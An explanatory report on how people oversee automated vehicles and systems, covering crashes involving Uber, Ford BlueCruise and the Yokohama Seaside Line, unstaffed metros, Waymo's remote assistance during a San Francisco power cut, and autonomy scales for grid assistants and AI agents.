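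The alert gave the operator no useful time. Uber had added the one-second delay because false detections could make the car brake hard, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies during it. But the system didn't sound an alert when the delay began, so the operator had to notice the danger without help, after the car had driven competently for 19 minutes.

Uber also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that an ordinary safety feature would have helped more than the person Uber employed to watch.

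A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings. If they had, they could have found out that operators were using their phones, much as Muni could have counted how often its operators switched to manual early at West Portal.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators badly, and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. It cited two further factors, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

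It seems right to hold the operator partly responsible, since her entire job was to watch the road. But a more conscientious operator would have worked in the same system, where a lapse of a few seconds could kill someone. Uber later put two people back in each car and began monitoring them in real time.

### Two crashes with hands-free driving

Ford's BlueCruise steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. It is an SAE level 2 system, so the driver still has to watch the road, and the car monitors whether they do. In March 2026, the NTSB reported its findings on two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night and killed three people. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

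On February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. A motorist who had avoided the Honda told investigators that its tail lights and hazard lights were off, according to WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026). The NTSB found that the Ford's driver was probably distracted by the navigation system.

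The driver received two alerts to watch the road 30 seconds before the crash, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, an article on a consumer website. At 70 mph, the driver would have been more than 900 m from the Honda at that point. The driver's gaze evidently triggered the alerts, since the car never detected the Honda. Such an alert can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but it can't show them what to look for or stop them looking away again.

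The second crash happened just over a week later on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Hyundai and a Toyota had stopped in the left lane, and both drivers had got out. A Ford Mach-E going 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit killed them both. It had about 2.6 times as much kinetic energy as it would have had at the limit. The NTSB found that its driver was drunk, using a phone and relying too much on the automation.

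The NTSB also found that the monitoring systems had not detected some of the drivers' glances away from the road. It recommended better detection of distraction, stronger rules for partial automation and better crash reporting. Ford replied that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That can be consistent with the NTSB's findings, because a level 2 system leaves some hazards to the driver even when it works as designed.

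Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said that people who can take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too, according to an Associated Press story that WTOP News carried. The crashes are consistent with that but don't prove it, because a drunk driver using a phone might also have hit those cars without BlueCruise.

The crashes also don't show whether BlueCruise is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because the three deaths are only those in two crashes that the NTSB investigated. No federal rule requires such systems to record data in a crash, so manufacturers often can't report properly which crashes involved them. *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, by Dnistran, reports that drivers have covered a billion miles with their hands off the wheel. Three deaths would be few for that distance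 if there were no others, since American roads as a whole have about 12 deaths per billion miles, although motorways are safer than average.

### Pedals and buttons that check for an operator

The oldest way to check on an operator is a pedal or handle that they must hold down, which stops the train if they let go. It detects only pressure. In January 2003, the driver of a train at Waterfall, near Sydney, had a heart attack, and the official inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had probably kept the pedal down. The train derailed on a curve, and seven people died. A parking remote with a button that the driver must hold down has the same weakness.

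A vigilance device sounds a warning if the operator hasn't touched the controls for a while, and brakes the train if they don't respond. This would probably catch an operator who had collapsed, and often one who was asleep, but it takes time. If the device waits 30 seconds and then allows 5 seconds for a response, a train at 80 mph travels 1.25 km before the brakes come on.

Pressing a button also takes very little attention. Bainbridge describes an older version of this problem in plants that made operators log instrument readings to keep them attentive. She notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A vigilance device tests whether someone can respond to a warning, so it does not show that they would notice a person on the track.

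To test attention directly, an employer would need to present something that only an attentive person would notice. Airport security software does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. This is harder with a moving train. Bainbridge warns against deliberately making the automation fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Simulators avoid this problem, but operators know they are being tested.

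### Cameras that watch the driver

A camera can check where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. This comes closer to testing attention than a pedal does, because a driver who isn't looking at the road can't see what is on it.

Short glances matter because drivers have so little time to respond, only 2.6 seconds in the motorway example. If the stopped vehicle comes into view as the driver begins a two-second glance at her phone, she has 0.6 seconds left when she looks up. A camera system that waits several seconds before sounding an alert would miss that glance. With a shorter delay, the alert would also sound when drivers check a mirror or a road sign, and they might learn to ignore it.

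In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on drivers' visual attention as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when partial automation was on, but others did not. Findings also differ on whether the driver's mental workload falls to an unhelpfully low level or stays about the same as in manual driving.

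Someone can also look at the road while thinking about something else, and eye direction alone won't reveal that. A camera might detect a tired driver's drooping eyelids, but it may not distinguish a drunk driver who is facing forwards from a sober one. Recording a driver also doesn't help if nobody is watching the video, as in the Tempe crash, where Uber's camera recorded the operator looking down.

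### Practice by hand

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Officers on Bastø Fosen's ferries do something similar, as they must dock by hand at least twice in every watch. Where manual control is too dangerous or expensive, Bainbridge recommended simulators. She thought simple ones could teach the basic behaviour of a system but not fast, accurate reactions.

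Some evidence supports practising the takeover itself. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, people took over about a second faster the second time. On a motorway, a driver who reacts a second sooner could stop short of something they would otherwise hit at 31 mph. But the second takeover came in the same experiment, often within the hour, and people may have been faster only because they expected it. The result doesn't show that one lesson would still help a driver a year later.

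Operators also need to practice under the conditions they would face in an emergency. BART operators drive by hand in the yards, which keeps them familiar with the throttle and brake, but driving at low speed prepares them poorly for judging a train's approach to a station at 50 mph. Washington's operators, after years of manual driving, instead had to learn how to supervise automatic operation.

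Bainbridge adds that nobody can rehearse a fault the designers haven't thought of. Operators therefore need to learn general ways of working out what is wrong, as well as set responses to known faults. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators hardly ever get to practise on real problems.

### Showing what the machine is doing

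A good display can help an operator notice a problem sooner. If a console shows a train's target speed next to its actual speed, the operator can see a missed braking point without judging it from the view ahead. Bainbridge recommended showing target values for this reason, but she also warned that an operator who has never known the machine to fail will stop looking at the display. She argued that if a computer can calculate the right value, it can also compare it with the actual one and sound an alarm.

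Touch might work better than another screen. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, asked ten people to judge which of three moving targets a cursor was following. A hidden person, standing in for an automatic system, controlled the cursor with a joystick. In one condition, participants rested a hand on a second joystick that moved with the first. In another they could only see it move, and in a third it stayed still.

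| Condition | Time spent on the right answer | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick still | 86.6% | 0.61 s |
| Joystick moving, seen only | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| Joystick moving, felt by hand | 88.3% | 0.49 s |

Participants were significantly more accurate when they felt the movement than when they only saw it. But touch improved accuracy by less than two percentage points compared with no information, and with ten young participants this is only weak evidence. Several said they had ignored the joystick they could see or found it distracting. Kongsberg Maritime's ferry levers similarly move to match the thrusters. A captain with a hand on the levers could feel the system push harder against the wind before the ferry had drifted much.

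A tenth of a second hardly matters on a fast train, where braking takes 12 seconds of the available time, but it matters more in parking, where the driver may have only 0.6 seconds in total.

### Machines that stop by themselves

If a person can't respond in time, the machine has to. Bainbridge bases the choice of response on how fast a failure develops. Manual shutdown is acceptable where an operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, thoroughly practised responses may be enough. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concludes that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

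Automatic train protection (ATP) follows this principle because it brakes whether or not the operator is attentive. Automatic emergency braking in cars does a similar job but is less dependable. Volvo's simulations suggest it would have prevented most versions of the Tempe crash, but in San Antonio the Ford's emergency braking did not respond to the stopped Honda.

A train operator can't drive past the ATP limit just by requesting more power, but in many cars, pressing the accelerator overrides the automation. The NTSB found that a Tesla Model 3 driver in Texas had overridden the automation by pressing the pedal all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The car crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman.

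Stopping is also a worse fallback on a motorway than on a railway or in a car park, because the drivers behind may not react in time. The two Fords hit stationary vehicles.

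## Moving the operator from the vehicle to a control room

Many metros now run trains with no operator on board. At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one line at grade of automation (GoA) 4, up from 13 in 2000, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). These lines made up 11 percent of the world's metro network by length. On such lines, equipment does some of the operator's work, and people in control rooms and stations do the rest.

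### What has to replace the operator

Watching the track is the hardest job to replace, so most unstaffed lines are designed to keep people off it. They run largely in tunnels or on viaducts, and many have platform screen doors, which form a barrier along the platform edge and open only when a train is standing there. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) found these doors at 77 percent of stations on automated lines, and at 87 percent of those built in the previous decade.

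The main alternative is intrusion detection, in which sensors detect a person or object on the track and trigger the brakes on approaching trains. This is less protective because the train still needs distance to stop. A train entering a station at 40 mph needs about 107 m at an emergency braking rate of 1.5 m/s². If someone falls onto the track 50 m ahead, the train can't stop in time even if the sensor responds instantly.

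The railway also needs an automatic check that the doors are closed. On Yokohama's Seaside Line, an unstaffed railway in Japan, station equipment signals a train to leave only when the train doors and platform gates are shut. This automates a decision that a BART operator makes at every stop. But a sensor that confirms a door is closed may not detect something thin caught in it, like the satchel strap that made Damian Lacey stop his BART train.

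When equipment fails on an unstaffed train, a controller has to find out what has failed and, if possible, reset it or switch it off remotely. Passengers need a way to call the control room, and controllers need loudspeakers to answer them and cameras to see what is happening.

If a remote restart doesn't work, somebody has to go to the train. UITP gives the average distance between metro stops as 1,376 m. A train that stops halfway between two of them is 688 m from the nearest platform, about 8 minutes' walk at 1.4 m/s. If only every third station has staff, they could have to walk for 25 minutes, unless another train can bring them closer. The Nuremberg metro retrained drivers as service staff who work in the stations and deal with problems on the spot, according to *Automation Myth #1*.

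### The driver's less visible duties

*Hidden roles of the train driver* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2011) reports three related studies of how drivers contribute to the Helsinki metro, beyond operating the power lever, brake and door buttons. At the time, Helsinki was planning to run the metro without drivers from 2014.

Karvonen and colleagues found that drivers also anticipate, observe and interpret what is happening around the train, and pass information between the people who keep the metro running. These duties are easy to overlook because they often leave no trace on the controls. A driver who sees a drunk man swaying near the platform edge might come in more slowly, and a record of the trip would show only that the train was slightly late. They concluded that a driverless metro could become less safe and give poorer service if nobody took over these duties.

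An earlier paper on the same metro, *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010), drew on 12 interviews and observation of four participants, all chosen by the metro organisation. This kind of study is good for finding duties that designers have missed, but it can't show how many accidents those duties prevent. Drivers who expect a computer to replace them may also emphasise what it can't do. The researchers' list of duties is still useful, because designers can ask who or what will do each one when the driver has gone.

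### What controllers do, with and without operators

BART's controllers work in a room below Lake Merritt station, in front of a board that shows the whole railway. They have some control over a train's speed and route, but Alan Weinberg, a controller for 25 years, told BART's podcast that their main job is to manage delays. They can turn a train back early, use the other track to send it around a blockage, or bring a spare train out of the yard. If a train is running badly, they may take it out of service before it enters the tube under the bay, where they would have few ways to route other trains around a breakdown.

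Others in the room manage the electricity supply, oversee maintenance and keep passengers informed. Training can take almost a year and a half, and about 40 percent of trainees drop out. In Streetsblog SF's *BART’s “Air Traffic Controller” Has a Unique View*, another controller, Kelly Robinson, describes having to respond in under a minute when something goes wrong. The job is understaffed, and controllers typically work 12-hour shifts and sometimes 60 hours a week.

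BART's controllers can radio an operator and ask what is wrong. Cort's *We're Doing This Together* describes drivers and traffic controllers as a tightly coupled team, although they work far apart. At GoA 4, controllers no longer have a teammate on the train who can see, hear and smell what is happening. *Automation Myth #1* therefore stresses that controllers must receive all the information they need to assess a situation correctly.

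At the time of the accident described below, the Seaside Line had three people in its control room. One watched the power supply and other facilities, and the other two watched every train and station. They could work the platform gates, make announcements and stop one train or all of them. This small team is probably enough on a normal day, but several trains may sometimes need help at once, each with passengers who want to know why they have stopped. Controllers also get less practice at handling problems as the trains run better, which is the difficulty Bainbridge identified.

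### The record of unstaffed lines

The available safety and punctuality figures are good. The Dubai Metro carried 275.4 million passengers in 2024 and was 99.7 percent punctual, according to *Dubai's self-driving transport strategy*, published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Honolulu's Skyline opened in 2023, and its project director, Vance Tsuda, says automation has caused no crashes or injuries there. A presentation from the Florence School of Regulation (2016) claims that Paris had had no accidents on its automated line and attributes this to platform screen doors.

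These claims come largely from people who run or promote the systems, and none compares an unstaffed line with a similar staffed one. Unstaffed lines also tend to be newer and to have platform screen doors, which would make a staffed line safer too. So the record is strong evidence that a metro can run safely without operators on board, but it does little to show that the safety comes from removing them.

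### The train that ran the wrong way in Yokohama

The Seaside Line had run unstaffed trains since 1994. On the evening of June 1, 2019, a train at Shin-Sugita station, the end of the line, set off backwards and hit the buffers. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) attributes the crash to a broken wire.

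The train had one wire that told its motors to run outbound, away from Shin-Sugita, and another that told them to run inbound. The fault developed in stages:

1. The outbound wire had been rubbing against a metal edge inside the train, and it broke during an outbound trip less than an hour before the accident. The motor controller remembered the last direction it had received, so the train carried on normally.
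2. The trip back to Shin-Sugita used the inbound wire, which still worked.
3. At Shin-Sugita, the station equipment ordered the train to go outbound. No signal reached the motor controller through the broken wire, so it kept the direction in its memory, which was now inbound.
4. The train reported back that it was set to go outbound. It took this from a different wire, the one that selected which end of the train was the front.
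5. The station equipment told the train to leave, and the motors drove it towards the buffers.

The train's function for detecting backward movement worked only when the direction signal was present, so the same broken wire sent the train the wrong way and disabled the check that should have stopped it. BART's protection at Fremont in 1972 had also depended too much on the part that failed.

The train reached 25 km/h in about eight seconds. The buffers could absorb a collision at 10 km/h, but at 25 km/h the train had about six times as much energy.

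An operator on board would probably have prevented this crash. The train had about 24.5 m of track behind it and accelerated at roughly 0.9 m/s². An operator who began braking at 1 m/s² within five seconds would have stopped it short of the buffers, and most people would notice sooner than that that they were moving backwards. The Board also points out that the crew of a staffed train would be expected to notice and stop.

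The controllers had no such chance, because they received no alarm before the train left. Their displays first showed a problem when its emergency brake came on. A passenger then used the call button to tell them that the train had gone backwards.

But a railway can catch this fault without putting a person on every train. A machine can compare the direction the wheels are turning with the direction ordered from the ground, and brake if they differ. The line's older trains had no memory of direction, so the Board presumes that they would not have moved. On ordinary trains, the motors generally can't receive power unless they also receive a direction.

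The new trains lacked this safeguard partly because nobody had clearly taken responsibility for checking how all the parts worked together. The railway expected the train's manufacturer to lead the design work. The manufacturer said it couldn't understand all the functions of the highly specialised automatic train operation (ATO) equipment, and that a supplier had kept some information secret. BART's three engineers had complained of a similar weakness almost fifty years earlier.

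Station staff boarded the train three minutes after the crash, and rescuers had brought out all the injured within 41 minutes. Shin-Sugita was one of only three staffed stations on the line, so help would presumably have taken longer to arrive at an unstaffed station. The Japan Times (2019) reported that trains ran again three days later with drivers at the controls. Even a railway with unstaffed trains may therefore need people who can drive them.

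### The American debate in 2026

The United States has few unstaffed lines, apart from Honolulu's and some small systems such as airport shuttles. Two larger cities may build them, according to *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, a 2026 Associated Press story published by KSL.

In April, the board of Washington's Metro backed a nearly $1 billion plan to upgrade the Red Line, including barriers at the platform edge. Trains could run without anyone in the cab from 2033 at the earliest. Los Angeles is reviewing the environmental effects of a new automated line under the Santa Monica Mountains, which would also have platform doors. Both projects still face financial and technical hurdles and may not go ahead.

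In New York, a campaign group called the Effective Transit Alliance wants to automate the Interborough Express, a planned light rail line between Brooklyn and Queens. Its main argument is that running extra trains costs little if they don't need operators. If a round trip takes 80 minutes, running a train every five minutes requires 16 trains, and running one every two minutes requires 40. With an operator on each train, the more frequent service would need at least 24 more operators on duty at any time. It would cut passengers' average wait from two and a half minutes to one.

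The transit agency forecasts 160,000 riders a day by 2045. Streetsblog NYC reports that the alliance's model predicts just under 200,000 with a train every five minutes at peak hours, and more than 200,000 with one every two minutes. Trains with operators can easily run every five minutes, so automation wouldn't account for all of the extra riders. The argument for platform doors is stronger because the alliance estimates they would cost $41 million, less than 1 percent of the project's $5.5 billion, and they are much simpler to include in a new station than to add to an old one.

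#### Whether it pays

Converting an old line is more expensive. The railway has to replace or modify its trains as well as the signalling, and fit protection at every platform. According to the International Railway Journal, UITP thinks the railway can recover the investment within a decade if it does the work when the old equipment needs replacing anyway.

That looks optimistic for the Red Line if the savings have to come from wages. Recovering $1 billion in ten years means saving $100 million a year, even without interest. If an operator costs $150,000 a year including benefits, that would pay for about 670 operators, probably far more than one line employs. Metro's chief executive, Randy Clarke, also says Metro will still need people to maintain the track and respond to emergencies. The case for the plan therefore depends heavily on how much the city values safer platforms and better service,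 and on how much of the old equipment it would have had to replace anyway.

#### Whether it is safe

John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, calls automation "a catastrophe waiting to happen" because passengers would have to evacuate themselves from a stopped train, beside a live third rail. The concern is serious, because passengers who wait 25 minutes in a dark tunnel for help may well decide to climb out. The industry evidently recognises the problem too, as UITP published a document on spontaneous evacuation of GoA 4 lines in 2025. Controllers can cut the power if they know that people are leaving the train, and talking to passengers early should make them less likely to leave. Staff still have to reach the train, so the best answer to the objection is to station enough of them along the line.

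Tsuda argues the opposite, that a partly automated train is less safe than a fully automated one because a person may overlook an open door and let the train leave. People do make this mistake, but a door sensor can prevent it on a staffed train too. An operator who can stop the train but can't override the door sensor seems safer than an operator or a sensor alone, though that doesn't settle whether the extra safety is worth the wages.

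David King, who researches automated transport at Arizona State University, thinks an automated railway needs a perfect record to keep the public's trust. Washington had drivers run its trains manually for fifteen years after the Fort Totten crash, which supports his view.

In New York's dispute over driverless trains, the union also wants two workers on every subway train, while the transit agency would like one. State lawmakers passed a bill to require two, Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025, and they passed it again in 2026. Going from two workers to none would be a much larger change than most cities had to negotiate when they automated a new line.

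### Driverless taxis that ask for advice

Driverless taxis run on streets that nobody can fence off, so they more often meet something their software can't interpret. When this happens to a car run by Waymo, the largest American operator, the software sends a question to a remote agent, who looks at the situation and answers. The software can then follow or reject the advice. The agent doesn't steer or brake, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff don't watch the cars continuously. Only a special team in the United States, which deals with crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

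In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. One agent can serve that many cars if each rarely needs help, but nobody could watch them all at once.

Delays in the connection also matter less when remote staff advise a car instead of driving it. Waymo puts the typical delay at 0.15 seconds each way for its agents in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those abroad, so sending a picture and getting a reply adds up to half a second. That makes little difference to a car waiting at a junction, but a car driven remotely at 10 mph would travel 2.2 m in the same time. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive cars at up to 10 mph, and gave no figure for its delay when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

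All seven companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it wrong information. One case doesn't show how often bad advice gets through, and every company refused to disclose how often its cars ask for help. Markey has asked federal regulators to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

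### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, which left cars waiting in the road for responses.

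Between noon and 11 p.m., just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage and made 1,593 stops there, according to The Voice of San Francisco. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stop lasted at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled cars, but it probably counted stops as cars.

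People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

Staffing arithmetic helps explain the backlog. The number of agents needed is

requests per hour × minutes per request / 60

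Waymo doesn't publish its request rate, so suppose its 3,000 cars normally make 1,000 requests an hour in total. If half of the 7,000 dark signals came within two busy evening hours, and each prompted a request, that would add 1,750 requests an hour.

| Situation | Requests per hour | Agents needed at 1 minute each | At 2 minutes each | At 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal evening | 1,000 | 17 | 33 | 50 |
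| Power cut, busiest hours | 2,750 | 46 | 92 | 138 |

With 70 agents and two minutes per request, fewer than half the agents are busy on a normal evening. During the power cut, they can answer 2,100 requests an hour but receive 2,750. After an hour, 650 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait about 19 minutes. The queue then grows more slowly, because waiting cars don't send new requests, but by then many cars are blocking junctions.

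If the same 7,000 requests had arrived evenly over 11 hours, 55 agents could have answered them all. So staffing for the average day, or even the average hour of a bad day, isn't enough. The time per request matters just as much, since agents who needed only one minute for each could have handled the busiest hours without a lasting queue.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. That seems fair, because stopping to request help is sensible for one car but hazardous when hundreds do it on the same streets. The stopped cars also blocked each other, as noted in an article on the website of Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology. Answering the second car in a line achieves nothing until the first one moves, so the real delays may have been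 longer than calculated.

Waymo can now send a message to its whole fleet during a large power cut, so cars no longer need to send a request about each dark signal. This replaces thousands of small decisions with one, which should prevent the same backlog, although a mistake in that decision would affect every car. Waymo has also trained more hotline staff and begun sorting problems by urgency, but it wouldn't tell the city when it would have more capacity to respond. One of the city's supervisors said state law would require Waymo to answer first responders within 30 seconds.

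An earthquake could raise many different questions that no single message would answer. The December power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If a car can't reach an agent, hiring more agents won't help, and the car has to move out of the way on its own.

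## Using trains and parking cars as a model for overseeing other automated systems

Planners were already using BART as a model for other automated vehicles in 1994, when the US government was funding research on automated highways, where specially equipped cars would drive themselves in reserved lanes. The Federal Highway Administration wanted lessons from comparable systems, and Hickman studied BART for the project. Engineers have since used the railway grades of automation for an electricity grid, and researchers have made similar scales for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little help.

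### BART as a model for automated highways

Hickman gives nine reasons for the comparison. Both systems serve the general public, rely heavily on automation, must be very safe and very reliable, affect the neighbourhoods around them, combine many kinds of equipment, and cover a wide area. They can also fail in similar ways, and both must recover quickly when they do.

The need to recover quickly is probably the most useful of these reasons, because a broken-down vehicle blocks everything behind it. In BART's first three years, passengers had to leave the train after one in four equipment failures, a record at least seven times worse than comparable railways'. After almost any fault on board, the train stopped and then continued slowly in degraded mode. BART had few sidings, so the slow train often stayed on the line across much of the network.

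Hickman advises designers to plan for "graceful decay", which means specifying from the start how the system will run when part of it has failed. He also wants them to study how drivers respond to information, especially in an emergency. BART took several years to improve the displays in its cabs.

Graceful decay would have been harder on a highway than on BART. Government Technology reported hopes of fitting up to three times more cars onto existing roads. Suppose a lane can carry 2,200 cars an hour when people drive at 70 mph. Each car then has about 51 m of road, including its own length, and follows 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead. With three times as many cars, each has about 17 m and follows 0.4 seconds behind, which is too close for any driver to react in time. If the automation failed and people had to drive at the same speed, two thirds of the cars would have to leave the lane.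 The driver would be a useful backup only if the system first slowed the cars or spread them out.

#### Independent review and a gradual start

Until the late 1960s, BART had only one engineer on its staff, a former consultant to the main contractor. The contractor, a consortium of engineering firms, designed the system and managed its construction, and BART did little to check its work. Hickman recommends a competent, independent technical review at every stage.

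A 1971 hazard analysis had found that a train could receive a higher speed command than intended, but the contractor had not investigated further by the time of the Fremont crash. As well as hazard analysis, BART needed someone with the authority to delay the opening until engineers had dealt with the danger.

BART's safety staff had little such authority. Until April 1972 they belonged to the operations department, which was under pressure to start running trains. BART then moved them to the finance department, where they were more independent but further from the people who understood the equipment. BART didn't form an independent safety department until 1975.

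Hickman also bases his advice on gradual deployment on BART, which opened the line between Oakland and Fremont two years before the tube under the bay. Later lines could benefit from experience with the first. He suggests starting an automated highway in one small corridor where the first users would gain clear benefits. A gradual start limits how many people a fault can affect, but it can't replace testing, since the Fremont crash happened on BART's first section.

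#### What became of automated highways

In 1991 Congress called for an automated highway prototype, and the Department of Transportation set up a consortium of nine organizations to develop one. The goal was public use by 2020, according to Government Technology. In August 1997 the consortium demonstrated self-driving vehicles on 7.6 miles of separated lanes on Interstate 15 in San Diego County (Cheon, 2003, *An Overview of Automated Highway Systems (AHS) and the Social and Institutional Challenges They Face*).

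The department then stopped funding the consortium. Money was short, and the department preferred safety technology that carmakers could introduce sooner. According to Menzies's *Review of National Automated Highway System Research Program*, a committee of 15 experts reviewed the programme and agreed with the decision. The committee thought seven years was too short to choose a design for a fully automated highway, and that managing by consensus had made the consortium slow to change direction. It also found that the consortium's duties to promote automated highways and to judge objectively whether they would work were in conflict.

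That conflict resembles the weakness Hickman had identified at BART, where the people responsible for finding problems were under pressure to open the railway. But nobody built the highways, so his other recommendations went untested there. Federal research moved to driver assistance, which keeps a person in charge of the car.

### Railway grades in a power-grid control room

Electricity grid operators watch for lines that may overload, and they reroute power or change how much a plant generates to prevent a blackout. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that would help them choose which action to take. The research comes from RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid.

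Marot and colleagues compare their assistant with the grades of automation (GoA) for trains and find it closest to GoA 2. But they think the railway grades don't adequately cover how a person and a machine exchange information, and leave out teamwork between operators in the control room. The higher grades are also meant to do without the operator, whereas RTE wants to make operators better at their work.

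GoA 2 is also an imperfect match because automatic train operation (ATO) keeps driving unless the operator stops it, while the grid assistant would mainly recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. That looks more like Waymo's system, in which a remote agent answers a question while the car waits, except that the grid keeps changing while the operator thinks.

Marot and colleagues give the example of an operator who, at 7:00, sees a forecast of trouble in one area at about 8:30. Only one action would prevent it, and the operator has a couple of minutes to start it. The forecast also shows possible overloads in another area at about 9:00, which the operator could correct in three ways. Waiting turns out to be best for the overloads, because by 8:00 a new simulation no longer shows them.

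The operator therefore has to act on an uncertain forecast in one area and wait in the other. A train operator who is unsure can usually brake, but a grid operator has no equivalent option, because doing nothing may cause a blackout and acting early may be an expensive mistake.

Marot and colleagues also worry that operators who follow persuasive recommendations will gradually lose their expertise. They want the assistant to report how the grid changed after each action, so that operators learn from their decisions. This kind of feedback is a good idea for any automated system whose effects are hard to see, but the railway grades don't cover it.

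### Levels for AI agents

ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard of AI terms, has a general automation scale with names much like those of the driving levels. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) summarises the levels, from lowest to highest, as no automation, assistance, partial automation, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. Under conditional automation, someone has to be ready to take over, as at SAE level 3.

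Terms like "partial automation" are less informative for AI than for cars. SAE International can specify exactly which parts of driving the machine does, because all drivers steer, control their speed and watch the road. An AI agent might write software one day and book a hotel the next, so its user learns little from the term about what they still have to do.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) solves part of this problem by grading the user's role instead of the task. The last column below shows roughly what happens if the user stops paying attention, and is not part of the paper's scale.

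| Level | User's role | What the user does | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and asks the agent for help | Very little happens |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | The user's share doesn't get done |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent waits or makes its own choice |
| 4 | Approver | Approves risky steps and helps when the agent is stuck | The agent works until it needs approval |
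| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can switch the agent off | The agent carries on |

Suppose a shop owner wants to update her website. At level 1, she writes the new pages and asks the agent to correct a paragraph. At level 2, they divide the pages between them, and she can take over any page the agent has started. At level 3, the agent writes the pages but asks her which products to feature. At level 4, it also chooses the products and asks her only before publishing. At level 5, it publishes the pages without asking, so customers may see a wrong price before she does.

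Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. The shop owner could use the same agent at level 2 for prices and level 4 for photographs, just as one car can have features at different SAE levels. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates setting the highest level at which an agent may operate, whereas carmakers assign their own levels.

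Levels on one scale do not correspond to the same levels on another. Between stations, a BART operator mostly watches and can stop the train, much like an observer at level 5 of the agent scale. Yet BART is only at GoA 2, because the railway relies on the operator to notice people and objects on the track. An observer of an AI agent may have the same controls even though no one relies on them to watch. To oversee the agent properly, the user needs to know whether the observer is optional or the only protection against some kinds of mistake.

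### Whether more automation means less control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to ranking systems on a single scale from human control to full automation. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) traces this practice to ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took the levels.

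Shneiderman objects that such a scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He thinks the SAE levels have the same problem. He would rather measure automation and human control separately, so that a system can score high or low on each.

A phone camera is highly automated and also gives the person a lot of control. It sets the focus and exposure, but the photographer chooses the picture and can tap the screen to focus on something else. An airbag is highly automated and gives the person no control, which is sensible because nobody could react in time. A bicycle has little automation and gives the rider a lot of control, which is what most cyclists want.

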